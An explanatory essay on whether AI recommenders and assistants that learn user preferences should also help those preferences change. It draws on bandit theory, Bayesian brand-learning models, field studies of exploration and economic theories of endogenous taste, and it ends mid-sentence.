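# Whether agents that learn user preferences should also help those preferences change

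## Agents that learn what people want, and what it means for a preference to change

A preference-learning agent is a computer system that infers what a person wants from choices, ratings or conversation and then acts on the inference. Examples include music and video recommenders, shopping agents, and AI assistants that keep a memory of their users. These agents are good at supplying more of what someone already picks. But people's tastes and values change over a lifetime, partly because of what they happen to come across, and these agents now determine much of what people come across. Researchers in economics, computer science and philosophy disagree about whether such an agent should only serve the preferences it has inferred or also help them change.

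Suppose a listener asks her assistant for music. The assistant has two years of her listening history, nearly all of it in one genre. It can play that genre or jazz, which she has never tried. Streaming services make this choice constantly. Deezer offers each user five personalised playlists of fifty tracks a day, and *Music Playlist Captioning at Scale with Large Language Models* (2026) describes their aim as balancing familiar tracks with new discoveries. For podcasts on Spotify, *Deploying Semantic ID-based Generative Retrieval for Large-Scale Podcast Discovery at Spotify* (2026) treats a show as a habit once the user has spent ten minutes on it in the past 28 days, and as unfamiliar if the user has never played it. The service may then favour unfamiliar shows on a page meant for discovery and familiar ones in the middle of a session.

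If the listener asks for jazz and gets her usual genre, most people would call that a fault. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) proposes the term "relational schema lock-in" for cases where an assistant's accumulated picture of a user overrides her current instruction without her permission. A vague request is harder to judge, because either kind of music would satisfy it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that an AI system that anchors people to their present values may prevent the experiences through which they grow. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) similarly argues that if a system satisfies current preferences too perfectly, people lose some of the friction that prompts them to revise those preferences.

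The obvious reply is that she asked for music, and a company that programs its assistant to broaden her taste is doing something she didn't ask for. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, would answer that no option is neutral, since any system that structures what people do also shapes what they come to want, even if it just plays her usual genre for another evening. This seems right, but it doesn't settle which option the assistant should choose, because two options that both influence her can still differ a lot in how much they intrude.

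### How an agent learns what someone wants

The agent repeatedly observes what the user does, infers a reward (a number for how good each option is to the user), and takes the action it expects to bring the most reward. Commercial recommenders mostly observe behaviour. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, report that companies have widely abandoned systems that use people's own ratings, because ratings predict behaviour less well. When there is little data on a user, collaborative filtering helps by inferring her preferences from those of people with similar behaviour or backgrounds.

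To infer what a user likes from what she chooses, the agent has to assume how the two are related. According to *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019), the usual assumption is that people choose "noisily optimally" with respect to stationary preferences. This means the user knows which option she likes best, picks it more often than any other despite occasional mistakes, and goes on liking it best. Chan and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, the agent can copy whatever the user has picked most often, and its expected total loss will stay finite however long the arrangement lasts. If the listener picks her favourite on nine evenings in ten, for example, then after a few weeks it will be so far ahead in the count that the agent will hardly ever get it wrong. The guarantee doesn't cover a user who is still learning what she likes.

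More recent theory partly relaxes the assumption. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) models a human and an assistant who share one reward. In each round the human sees her current preference and acts, and the assistant responds after seeing only her action. Her preference may differ from round to round, but the model fixes the whole sequence before play begins, so the assistant cannot alter it. When preferences may depend on earlier rounds, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove fundamental limits to learning how to assist. A music assistant whose playlists shape its listener's taste belongs in that harder setting, although the proof concerns an adversary who picks preferences to make the assistant's task difficult, and a real listener's taste presumably changes in ways that make it less so.

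### When a choice is a guide to welfare

Economists call a preference inferred from a person's choices a *revealed preference*, as opposed to what she says she wants or would endorse on reflection. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), AI researchers who learn preferences from behaviour often take this approach for granted. In *How are Preferences Revealed?* (2008), Beshears, Choi and colleagues distinguish revealed preferences, the tastes that would explain someone's observed actions, from normative preferences, which represent her actual interests. Economists mostly treat the two as identical, assuming that whatever a person chose was better for her. Beshears and colleagues think that is fine when a ten-year-old picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla.

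The step from choice to welfare rests on three assumptions:

- The person knows her options, including how much she would enjoy each of them.
- Her tastes stay the same between the choice that the agent observed and the occasion on which it acts.
- Her choice is free of error, such as inattention, confusion or an impulse she would disown.

Arguably a fourth should be added, which is that the choice is independent of the agent. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that repeated selection may reflect earlier exposure as well as an existing preference, so a user's next prompt to an assistant may depend partly on the assistant's previous replies.

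Beshears and colleagues list five conditions under which people's choices tend to be a poor guide to what they want: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and costs and benefits that fall at different times. Their evidence on passive choice comes from four companies that changed the default in their retirement savings plans. Six months after hire, 25% to 43% of employees were in the plan when they had to sign up, compared with 86% to 96% when the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out. The employees' taste for saving is unlikely to have differed that much. An autoplay queue is also a default, and a fair part of any listening history consists of tracks that played because the listener didn't skip them.

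When a benefit comes late, as it may with unfamiliar music, a person's preference can depend on when she makes the choice. In an example from Beshears and colleagues, a person gives all future effects half the weight of present ones. She considers a task that has a value of −4 when she does it and 6 one period later. Well in advance, she values the task at −2 + 3 = 1, so she plans to do it. When the time comes, she values it at −4 + 3 = −1, so she doesn't. Her plan and her action reflect conflicting preferences, and the choices alone don't show which one is truly hers.

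Some economists would still rather rely on people's choices than let an expert overrule them. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) defend letting choices guide welfare judgements because they are choices, whether or not they reflect some deeper objective. Their rule, roughly, ranks *x* above *y* if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available, and gives no ranking where her choices conflict. This position is modest and attractive, but it fits the listener badly. Jazz has always been in the catalogue and she has never picked it, so the rule ranks her usual genre above jazz, even though she has no idea what jazz is like for her. Bernheim and Rangel do allow an analyst to exclude some choices from the evidence, but the argument for excluding choices made in ignorance can't come from the choices alone. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) raises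 a related problem for AI: revealed preferences are reliable only for choices that people actually encounter.

Researchers who measure recommenders know that more viewing doesn't necessarily mean viewers are better off. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, estimates how much viewing the recommender generates but avoids precise claims about viewers' welfare.

### Exploration and exploitation

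Trying jazz has a price, since the evening might be a dull one, and it also has a use, since the listener learns something for later evenings. Mathematicians study this trade-off as a *bandit problem*, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A player faces several options, or arms. Each arm *k* pays a random reward with an average μₖ that the player doesn't know. In each round the player picks one arm and sees the reward of that arm only. *Exploitation* means picking the arm that looks best on present evidence, and *exploration* means picking an arm partly for what it teaches, at some expected cost now. The standard measure of failure is *regret*, the reward lost by not having picked the best arm throughout. If μ* is the best average and aₜ the arm picked in round *t*, then

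regret after T rounds = Σₜ (μ* − μ_{aₜ}), summed from t = 1 to T.

If the best arm has an average reward of 0.8, each pick of an arm that averages 0.5 adds 0.3 to the player's expected regret. Chan and colleagues cite a classical result that, in some version of the problem, the expected regret of any strategy grows at least as fast as the logarithm of time, and that known methods achieve this rate. The logarithm grows slowly, only doubling between round 100 and round 10,000, so a good player keeps exploring but does it less and less.

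A listener can build up a great deal of bandit regret without feeling any displeasure, because she never hears what she is missing. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) uses "regret" in something closer to its everyday sense, to mean the displeasure of finding that a rejected alternative would have been better.

A person using a music assistant and the assistant itself each face a bandit problem, in which they learn from repeated choices which music she enjoys. The assistant has less information, since in the set-up of Chan and colleagues it sees which option she asks for but never how much she enjoyed the result. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2025) find in *A Theory of Preference Discovery* that people's choices eventually settle, though not necessarily on what they truly like best. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026) observe in *How do you know you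 won't like it if you've (never) tried it?* that firms and platforms often design the sequence of experiences from which people learn.

### Four things that can lie behind a new choice

Suppose the listener's history shows no jazz in March and three jazz sessions a week by June. Her choices have changed, and at least four different changes in her could explain why.

A preference can change when someone learns a new fact about an option. Someone who is indifferent between two lottery tickets will prefer one of them once she learns that it has won, though she wanted a winning ticket all along. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, use this example for what they call derived preference change. They contrast it with fundamental change, which alters a preference that doesn't rest on any other.

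A person who has always avoided raw fish tries sushi and finds the first bite delicious. Chapman and Gneezy (2024), in *Change Behavior, Motivation Will Follow(?)*, describe this as uncovering a preference that already existed but that the person didn't know about. One try can be enough, although some activities require skill before people enjoy them. Downhill skiing, for example, frightens most beginners.

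**Growth of a new taste.** Someone who starts drinking coffee to fit in with friends finds it bitter at first, but after many cups she likes it. Chapman and Gneezy suggest several mechanisms: people tend to like things more after repeated exposure, they stop noticing the unpleasant part, and they come to associate the taste with the lift from caffeine. To check that the taste itself has changed, one can ask whether she would happily drink good decaffeinated coffee alone. If she wouldn't, she has learned a new way to get something she already wanted, such as alertness or fitting in. Habit can also be mistaken for a new taste, because repetition can make an activity easier, and so more frequent, without making it more enjoyable.

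**Change in the values by which a person judges her tastes.** Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, distinguishes self-cultivation, in which a person acquires habits or skills that serve values she already has, from aspiration, in which she acquires new values. The Philosophers' Magazine's review of *Aspiration*, Callard's book on the subject, gives the example of a student in a music appreciation class who works to stay awake. She doesn't yet care for the music as she hopes to, but has something closer to a *second-order preference*, a preference about which preferences to have. Callard insists that such a change can be the person's own work, which matters if an assistant is to play a part in it.

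Not everyone accepts that tastes change. Strohmaier and Messerli discuss a 1977 argument by the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker that stable tastes could explain even addiction and fashion. On this account, heroin users have always wanted euphoria, and past use changes how easily they can achieve it. Strohmaier and Messerli reply that a model with stable tastes may fit people's behaviour and still be wrong about their preferences. Heroin acts on the nervous system, and if preferences are states of that system, it would be odd if the drug left them unchanged. This reply is persuasive for heroin, but the two accounts are much harder to tell apart when someone comes to enjoy jazz.

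An agent that sees only choices cannot easily tell these apart. Franklin and colleagues cite a 2018 formal result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that no observer can recover both a person's preferences and her degree of rationality from her behaviour without assumptions about what counts as rational. The March record illustrates the problem. If she discovered a settled taste, then her choices in March did not reflect it, and a better agent would have found the jazz sooner. If the taste grew, those choices reflected her preferences at the time, and it is much less clear that the agent got anything wrong.

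### The listener and the jazz

A numerical version of the case distinguishes these possibilities. A session scores 1 if it pleases the listener and 0 if it doesn't. Her familiar genre pleases her in 6 sessions out of 10, so its value is 0.6. Jazz is unfamiliar, and its value to her, *J*, is unknown.

New facts, such as a friend's recommendation, can change her guess about *J* before she hears any jazz. If her taste is settled, *J* is a fixed number between 0 and 1, and she learns it by listening. If her taste grows, *J* depends on how many jazz sessions she has had. A change in her values would change how she scores sessions, because a session she would have marked 0 in March for being difficult might earn a 1 in June for the same reason.

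An agent that only exploits compares 0.6 with its guess about *J*. If the guess is lower, it plays the familiar genre, learns nothing about jazz, and starts the next evening with the same guess. Does the agent keep her preferences from changing, or would she have stayed with the familiar genre without it? Is the agent obliged to explore sometimes, even though she has to sit through the sessions that fail? And if it tries to widen her taste, when does help become manipulation, a term whose definition is disputed?

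## People who are still finding out what they like

The listener has never played jazz, so nothing in her history shows whether she would enjoy it. Shops' records have the same gap for every brand a household has never bought. Since the 1980s, economists have modeled how shoppers deal with not knowing whether they would like a brand. In these models, shoppers know they are uncertain, and one way they can learn is by trying the brand. Their tastes stay fixed throughout, so these are models of *preference discovery*.

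### How each try changes the guess

Much of this work builds on a model that Tülin Erdem and Michael Keane published in 1996. *Learning Models* (Ching, Erdem and Keane, 2013) explains it using a shopper who is unsure of a brand's quality. The model also applies to the listener if "quality" means how much she enjoys a kind of music. Suppose she rates listening sessions out of ten and knows from long experience that her usual genre averages 6. She doesn't know her true average for jazz, *Q*. The model represents her guess about *Q* as a bell curve (a normal distribution) with mean m₀ and variance v₀, where a larger variance means she is less sure.

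One session doesn't settle the matter, because the same music can please her more on some days than on others. Her rating of any one session is therefore *Q* plus random noise with variance s². After the first session, Bayes' rule gives her a new guess and a new variance:

m₁ = [v₀ / (v₀ + s²)] × rating + [s² / (v₀ + s²)] × m₀

v₁ = 1 / (1/v₀ + 1/s²)

Her new guess is a weighted average of her previous guess and the rating she just gave. The rating gets more weight when the sessions vary less. After N sessions, the variance of her guess is 1 / (1/v₀ + N/s²), where v₀ is the variance of her initial guess and s² is the variance between sessions. It shrinks towards zero as she hears more.

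Suppose her first guess for jazz is 5, with a variance of 4, and ratings of single sessions have a variance of 12 around her true liking. She rates her first session 9. That rating gets a weight of 4/16, or a quarter, so her guess rises from 5 to 6 and the variance falls from 4 to 3. It takes nine sessions in all to bring the variance down to 1. The order of good and bad sessions makes no difference in this model, which keeps the computation manageable, though a real listener may well give her first impression more weight.

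Two listeners with the same taste and the same first guess about jazz can end up with different opinions of it because one happened to hear better sessions. Ching and colleagues see this as a strength of the model, since people presumably aren't born with brand preferences. An agent that compares listening histories should therefore be wary of treating different histories as evidence of different tastes.

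People also learn about things without trying them. Advertisements and friends' opinions enter the formulas the same way sessions do, usually with more noise, but they don't take up the listener's evening. *Empirical Models of Learning Dynamics* (Ching, Erdem and Keane, 2015) describes a 2013 study by Zhao and colleagues in which book buyers learned more from online reviews of a title than from their own experience with other books in the genre.

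### The gain from trial

A forward-looking person in the model values each option by adding two amounts:

value of an option = expected enjoyment now + expected value of later choices, given what she will know by then

Another session of her usual genre leaves the listener's knowledge as it was, whereas a session of jazz improves it. Ching and colleagues call the resulting difference the *gain from trial*, G:

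G = E[later value | she tries jazz now] − E[later value | she plays her usual genre now]

If she doesn't mind risk and neither kind of music costs extra, she should try jazz whenever m + G is greater than 6, where m is her current guess. A shop can therefore sell a new brand at a higher price than a familiar one of the same expected quality, because the buyer gets information along with the product.

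The reason G is positive is easiest to see in her last session, when there is no later choice to improve. If she knew *Q*, she would play jazz whenever *Q* was above 6 and so always get the larger of *Q* and 6. Without knowing *Q*, she relies on her guess, and she loses out whenever the guess and the truth lie on opposite sides of 6. Better information reduces the average loss from such mistakes, so it raises what she can expect from the last session. The same reasoning applies to the session before it, and so on back to the present. A trial is worthless only if no result could change what she plays afterwards. A bell curve gives every range of values some probability, so in this model G is always above zero, though it may be tiny.

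Shoppers have another reason to want information, since they can use it to judge how much cheaper an inferior brand would have to be to be worth buying. This doesn't apply to the listener, because she pays one subscription for everything.

The gain is smaller if she already knows a lot about jazz, or if single sessions are a poor guide to her average enjoyment, because one more session then changes her guess less and is less likely to change what she plays. With the numbers above, the first session typically changes her guess by about 1 point (the standard deviation of the change) and the tenth by less than 0.3. If she still rates jazz at 5 after nine sessions, the tenth would have to raise her guess by more than three times the typical amount for jazz to match her usual genre.

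### Twenty evenings

The gain is easiest to calculate in a simpler case, again with scores between 0 and 1, where her usual genre is worth 0.6 a session. Suppose she thinks there is a 0.3 chance that jazz is worth 0.9 to her and a 0.7 chance that it is worth only 0.3, and that a single session would reveal which. Her expected enjoyment from a first jazz session is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.48, which is 0.12 less than from her usual genre.

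If jazz turns out to be worth 0.9, she switches and is better off by 0.3 in every later session. If it turns out to be worth 0.3, she goes back to her usual genre and loses nothing more. The average gain per later session is therefore 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. With 19 sessions left after the trial,

gain from trial = 19 × 0.09 = 1.71

net gain = 1.71 − 0.12 = 1.59

The trial is worthwhile if at least two sessions remain after it, since one session would make up for only 0.09 of the 0.12 lost in the trial.

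In seven cases out of ten, the trial disappoints her and leaves her worse off by 0.3. In the other three, she gains 0.3 that evening and 5.7 over the evenings that follow. So a trial can be well worth making even if she will probably regret it. With 19 sessions to come, it is worthwhile as long as the chance that she would love jazz is above 1 in 21, or about 5%.

A short-sighted (in economics, "myopic") chooser compares 0.48 with 0.6 and never tries jazz, whether she has 19 sessions left or 19,000.

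The result depends heavily on the assumption that one session reveals everything. Suppose instead that a session of jazz pleases her with probability 0.9 if she has a taste for it and 0.3 if she doesn't. A good first session then raises her estimate of the chance that jazz will please her to about 0.64, barely above the figure for her usual genre, and a bad one lowers it to about 0.33. If she decides for good on that evidence, each later session gains her only 0.018 on average, a fifth of the earlier figure, and it takes seven later sessions to make up for the trial. She can do better by revising her choice as she hears more. Music that takes several evenings to judge is therefore harder to justify trying than music she can judge in one, even if she has the same chance of loving it.

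### Why people stay with what they know

So far the listener has cared only about averages. Someone who dislikes risk also minds not knowing what she will get. For a standard form of risk aversion, the formula that Ching and colleagues give in the later survey amounts to ranking options, for the present session, by

m − (r/2) × (v + s²)

where r measures how strongly she dislikes risk. The noise s² counts against both kinds of music. The uncertainty v counts only against the unfamiliar one.

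In the ten-point version, her first guess about jazz has a variance of 4. If r is 0.5, her uncertainty lowers the score for jazz by 0.25 × 4 = 1 point. Even if she expected jazz to average 6.5, she would treat it as a 5.5 and stay with her usual genre at 6, unless the gain from trial made up the half-point difference. The model explains brand loyalty the same way. A shopper may buy the familiar brand even when she expects the other to be better, and Ching and colleagues describe loyalty as the extra price she will pay for familiarity.

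A shopper has the most to gain from trying the options she knows least about, but her dislike of risk also discourages her most from trying them. Economists had modelled the gain from trial and the dislike of risk separately in 1988, and Erdem and Keane combined them in one model that researchers could estimate from purchase records. If risk aversion dominates in a category of goods, shoppers should stick to a brand, and if the gain from trial dominates, they should switch often.

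The evidence that shoppers look ahead is mixed. Ching and colleagues report that including this behavior in their model improved its fit to detergent purchases only modestly, and that it mattered more for diapers. It's also unclear how risk-averse a person should be about music, where the worst outcome is a dull evening. If the listener avoids jazz because of that risk, she may miss out on a lot.

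### Whether people explore too little

It can be reasonable for a person not to try something, even if it would have made her happier. If a listener thinks there is only a one in thirty chance that she would love jazz, she is right to stay with her usual genre, though one in thirty such listeners will miss music they would have loved. To show that people explore too little, a researcher has to compare the expected benefit of trying something new with what they would give up to try it.

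In February 2014 a 48-hour strike closed 171 of the London Underground's 270 stations for at least part of the time, and many commuters had to find another way to work. In the working paper *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015) used travel-card records to see whether these commuters went back to their old routes afterwards. The study follows 18,113 people who took the Underground between 7 and 10 a.m. on every non-strike working day in a four-week period and who travelled on at least one of the two strike days. It compares those who changed their usual journey during the strike with those who didn't.

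Some commuters were still using a different route eight days after the strike. Among people who had made exactly the same trip every morning before it, those who changed route during the strike were 5.4 percentage points more likely than the others to be making a different trip eight days afterwards. The group that changed route partly selected itself, because people who like trying routes are more likely to be in it. When Larcom and colleagues instead compared people whose usual station closed with everyone else, the difference was 2.6 points. They prefer the higher figure, because the comparison by station misses people who had to reroute when the station where they changed trains closed.

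Commuters who had left their usual route also cut their travel time by about 1% more than the others, which is roughly 20 seconds on a 32-minute journey, or 40 seconds a day. Larcom and colleagues valued this saving using survey research on how much commuting lowers life satisfaction. If the saving lasts four years, it is worth about £380. If commuters had been searching in the best possible way, they would have refused to try the most promising new route for a single day unless paid more than £380. Since hardly anyone dislikes a new route that much, the researchers conclude that commuters experiment too little.

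The £380 is probably too high. If the 5% or so who switched account for the whole average saving of 40 seconds, each of them saves about 13 minutes a day, which seems a lot out of little more than an hour on the network. If switchers saved two minutes a day instead, the average would be 6 seconds and the £380 would fall to about £57. The four years are also an assumption, since the data end just over a week after the strike. But Larcom and colleagues regard their estimate as conservative, because it leaves out comfort and crowding, and because a strike is an unpleasant time to try a new route. Even £57 would be a surprisingly high price for one morning's experiment, so the conclusion may hold even if the estimate is much lower.

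Larcom and colleagues claim that the strike left commuters better off overall. About 95% of the commuters who changed route during the strike gained nothing from it and lost 4.5 minutes per journey while it lasted. The others can keep their better route for years, and Larcom and colleagues calculate that saving each of them 37 seconds a day would be enough to outweigh everyone's delays.

In the journal version of the paper, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2017) still find lasting changes in behaviour but conclude more cautiously that search costs *alone* are unlikely to explain why people had missed better routes. In *Mind the gap*, a newspaper column on the published article, Ormerod says that the article's sample is much larger, at nearly 100,000 commuters, and that, as before, the gains to those who switched outweigh the time everyone else lost.

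The strike is limited evidence about tastes, because much of what commuters learned was probably factual, such as which route was quicker. Larcom and colleagues cite an estimate that distances on the Underground map and real distances have a correlation of only 0.22, and the strike had a stronger effect on people who live where the map is more distorted. Those commuters could have learned some of the same things from a better map, but the listener couldn't have looked up how much she would enjoy jazz. Taste may have played a part for some commuters. One told the BBC that the river boat was "a great journey" and that he would probably take it home as well. But travel-card records don't distinguish a commuter who found a faster route from one who found a more pleasant one.

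### Decisions by coin toss

*Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2020) studies decisions in which taste presumably plays a larger part, such as whether to quit a job or end a relationship. In 2013 Levitt set up a website where people who couldn't decide could toss a virtual coin. In most cases heads meant making the change and tails meant leaving things as they were for at least two months. The study covers 22,511 tosses, with surveys two and six months later.

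On important decisions, people who tossed heads were 11 percentage points more likely to report having made the change than those who tossed tails. Because chance alone decided who got heads, Levitt could attribute the later difference in happiness between the two groups to the changes the coin had caused. He divided that difference by the difference in the share of people who made the change, and estimated that a change made because of the coin raised happiness after six months by 2.15 points on a ten-point scale, with a standard error of 0.65. People who are truly torn between two options should on average do equally well with either, so Levitt suggests that people may be too cautious about big changes.

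The estimate of 2.15 points comes from a difference of only about a quarter of a point in happiness between the whole heads group and the whole tails group. Dividing by the small share of decisions that the coin changed multiplies this difference by nine. The method is legitimate, but it also multiplies any bias, and Levitt discusses several possible sources. His subjects were mostly young, male and highly educated, many followed his Freakonomics books and podcast, and all were willing to let a coin help decide whether to leave a partner. Many never answered the later surveys, and those who did may not always have told the truth. He concludes that the coin's effect on behaviour is probably overstated, but sees less reason to think that the estimated effect on happiness is badly wrong.

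For smaller decisions, such as whether to dye one's hair or join a gym, he found no measurable effect on happiness at either date, though people who made a change because of the coin were more likely to say they had decided correctly. Trying an unfamiliar genre for an evening is much closer to these decisions than to quitting a job, so the coin-toss study gives little reason to think it would make the listener happier.

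People's happiness six months later also doesn't show what happened to their tastes. A woman who is happier after leaving her job may have discovered that she always preferred other work, may have come to like the new work by doing it, or may just have a better boss. For important decisions, the effect on happiness after two months was small and not statistically significant. The delay would fit a taste that takes time to grow, but also the ordinary disruption of changing jobs.

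Unlike Levitt's coin toss, the strike could reveal too little exploration but not too much, because it only pushed people to try new routes. The coin pushed people both toward change and away from it. If Levitt's subjects had been too eager for change, those who tossed tails should have ended up happier, but for important decisions the opposite happened.

Laboratory results mostly agree with the strike study. Larcom and colleagues cite a 2012 paper by Anderson, which surveys and reports experiments in which people explore less than is optimal under the standard model. In a 2011 experiment by Caplin, Dean and Martin, people stopped searching once they had found something good enough, but Larcom and colleagues point out in a summary for VoxEU that the experiment didn't test whether stopping was a mistake. They also suggest that journey-planning apps might nudge travellers to experiment more.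 That is reasonable for commuting, where the evidence is fairly good, but there is hardly any evidence that people acting alone explore too little in matters of taste such as music.

### What a choice reveals while someone is learning

Suppose a hundred listeners all hold the beliefs in the twenty-evening example, and the beliefs are accurate, so 30 of them would prefer jazz if they knew it. If they are all short-sighted, none of them ever plays jazz. An agent that takes each choice as a revealed preference will conclude that they all prefer their usual genre, and it will be wrong about 30 of them. If they all look ahead, they all play jazz on the first evening, and the same agent will be wrong about 70. Their choices don't match their tastes until the second evening, when 30 play jazz and 70 don't.

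In both cases the agent's mistake on the first evening is systematic, so averaging over more listeners in the same position won't remove it. Under the "noisily optimal" assumption that Chan and colleagues describe, a departure from the best option is an occasional slip. But a listener who tries jazz while expecting to enjoy it less is choosing deliberately, as is one who avoids it because she dislikes risk.

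An agent also can't infer these motives from choices alone. Ching and colleagues note that raw purchase data don show how much of a person's behaviour comes from risk aversion and how much from the gain from trying products, and that a researcher can separate the two only by assuming a particular model. They add that when consumers are still learning, the demand curve for a product depends on what they know as well as what they like. An advertisement can shift the curve without changing anyone's tastes, and economists can then no longer use the area under it to measure how much consumers benefit.

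An agent can at least consider how much experience a user had with the options when making each choice. In the Erdem–Keane model, researchers learn how much people value different brands from shoppers who have used all of them many times, because those shoppers have little left to find out. The listener knows her usual genre that well, but not jazz. Two years of her history may contain hundreds of sessions, but the agent has never observed her choosing between the two genres when she knew what both were like.

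## Tastes that are made by experience

So far the listener has had a fixed liking for jazz and only needed to discover it. But how much she enjoys jazz may depend on how much of it she has heard. Economists call a preference *endogenous* if it depends on a person's own past consumption, surroundings or choices.

Suppose a jazz session is worth 0.3 to her at first, and each session adds 0.1 to the value of the next until it reaches 0.9. Her usual genre stays at 0.6. If she switches to jazz for 20 sessions, she does badly to begin with:

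| Jazz session | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment of that session | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Running total compared with her usual genre | −0.3 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.3 | 0 | +3.9 |

She falls 0.6 behind, breaks even after the seventh session and ends 3.9 ahead, with a total of 15.9 instead of 12.

Trying jazz once wouldn't help her, because she would correctly conclude that it is worth 0.3 to her and that she prefers her usual genre. But she would benefit from switching if she listened to jazz for more than seven sessions.

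The result depends on how her liking grows. If it rose by only 0.05 per session, she would break even after the thirteenth session and end 2.1 ahead. If it stopped rising at 0.5, every session would leave her worse off, even though her first three sessions would be identical to those in the good case.

### Stable tastes and growing skill

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, apply their argument for stable tastes to music. In their model, people don't want music as such. They want appreciation, which they produce from listening time and skill:

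U = U(M, Z)

M = M(t, S)

Sⱼ = h(Mⱼ₋₁, Mⱼ₋₂, …, Eⱼ)

Her utility U is an unchanging function of M, the appreciation she gets from music, and Z, everything else she enjoys. Appreciation depends on the time t she spends listening and on her skill S, which Stigler and Becker call music capital. Her skill in period j comes from the appreciation she produced in earlier periods and from her education E.

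What changes is the cost of appreciation, which in this model is roughly

cost = (value of an hour) / (appreciation gained from an extra hour) − (value of the future hours saved by the added skill)

If we leave out the last term, the listener at first needs 3.3 jazz sessions for one unit of appreciation, compared with 1.7 sessions of her usual genre. From the seventh jazz session on, she needs only 1.1. She plays more jazz because each unit of appreciation now takes fewer sessions, much as she might buy more of a fruit when its price falls. The last term lowers the figure for early sessions, because they also build skill that she will use later. It is larger for the young, who have more time left to use the skill.

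A skilled listener also needs less time for the same appreciation, so her listening hours may fall as her skill grows. They are more likely to rise if her demand for appreciation is elastic, meaning that she wants much more of it when it takes less time. An agent that measures liking by hours played could therefore underestimate how much a listener likes the music when she is getting more out of fewer hours.

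In Stigler and Becker's model of a harmful addiction such as heroin, past use lowers the stock instead of raising it. If users' demand for euphoria is inelastic, they take more and more heroin while getting less and less euphoria from it.

Stigler and Becker concede that nobody can prove directly that tastes are stable. They defend the assumption as more productive, because economists who explain behaviour by a change in taste stop looking for causes. This is a fair point about research habits, but the researcher doesn't observe a listener's skill at appreciating music, and can explain almost any rise in listening by supposing that the skill has grown.

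### How past use raises present desire

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, work out when past consumption makes people consume more. They apply the word "addiction" very broadly, to music, work and religion as well as to cocaine. In a simplified form of their model, c is how much jazz the listener plays, y is everything else she consumes, and S is her stock of past listening:

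enjoyment now = u(y, c, S)

change in S = c − δS

The stock grows as she listens and fades at a rate δ. She looks ahead and makes the plan that gives her the most enjoyment overall, discounting future enjoyment at a rate σ. More listening today then leads to more listening later if and only if

(σ + 2δ) × a_cS > −a_SS

The term a_cS measures how much a larger stock adds to her enjoyment of one more session. a_SS is negative and measures how quickly further additions to the stock become less valuable or, for a harmful good, more damaging. The added enjoyment from past listening has to outweigh the rising full cost of another session, including its consequences for the future. If she discounts the future at 10% a year and the stock fades at 20%, then σ + 2δ is 0.5, and a_cS has to be more than twice the size of a_SS. For someone who ignores the future, any positive a_cS is enough.

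When the effect is strong, small differences in history can grow. Becker and Murphy derive a straight-line relation between a person's stock and her consumption. Suppose a fifth of the stock fades each week, and a listener with stock S plays 0.3 × S − 1 jazz sessions a week. At a stock of 10 she plays two sessions, which exactly replace what fades. Two listeners who start at 11 and 9 play 2.3 and 1.7 sessions in the first week, and the distance of each one's stock from 10 then grows by 10% a week. After 20 weeks one plays about four sessions a week and the other has given up jazz.

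Becker and Murphy use such tipping points to explain why few people consistently smoke just a little. The two listeners follow the same rule and differ only in how much jazz they had heard at the start, so it would be a mistake to infer from their later listening that one was born to like it.

### Getting used to what one has

Other economists accept that preferences themselves change. *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (von Weizsäcker, 2013) presents a theory in which a person's preferences move towards those that go with what she currently consumes. Von Weizsäcker calls preferences *adaptive* if whenever someone used to x prefers y to x, she still prefers y once she is used to y. For example, a Berliner with adaptive preferences who would rather live in Paris will still prefer Paris after moving there. Fixed preferences meet this condition trivially. Philosophers often use "adaptive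 preferences" to mean wants that people have trimmed to fit poor options.

His example with two goods shows how this works. Let R be the amount of jazz she plays relative to her usual genre, H an average of past values of R that gives more weight to recent ones, and p the price of jazz relative to her usual genre, as if she paid per track:

R = b × H^μ × p^(−1/γ)

change in H = a × (R − H)

The constant b reflects her basic leaning towards jazz, γ measures how reluctant she is to substitute one genre for the other, and a measures how fast she adapts. The number μ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the past affects present taste. If γ = 2 and μ = 0.5, and the price of jazz falls by half, R rises by 41% at once. The new habit then raises R further, and in the long run R reaches twice its original value. Because μ is below 1, each increase is smaller than the one before, so her listening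 levels off.

In support of his theory, von Weizsäcker cites statistical studies of consumer demand, which find that people who have consumed more of something tend to buy more of it later. He also recalls that the Prussian kings struggled to get their subjects to eat potatoes, but that the subjects preferred them once they were used to them. Over short periods the effect can reverse, since someone who has eaten meat for several days may want fish. A listener who skips jazz after three evenings of it may just want a change, so an agent would have to compare longer periods to see whether her taste for it was growing.

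### Tastes that people pick up from one another

Stigler, Becker and von Weizsäcker mostly consider a person's own past. Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, looks at markets and other economic institutions, which affect whom people meet, what tasks they do and what they have to do to earn a living. He argues that institutions influence preferences by framing choices, strengthening or weakening people's inner motives, changing which norms benefit the people who follow them, and affecting what work people do and how children and adults learn values. He thinks people acquire most preferences much as they acquire an accent, often without intending to.

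His model of this process follows the share p of a population that has taste x, while everyone else has taste y. How fast x spreads depends on what it does for those who have it and on how common it already is:

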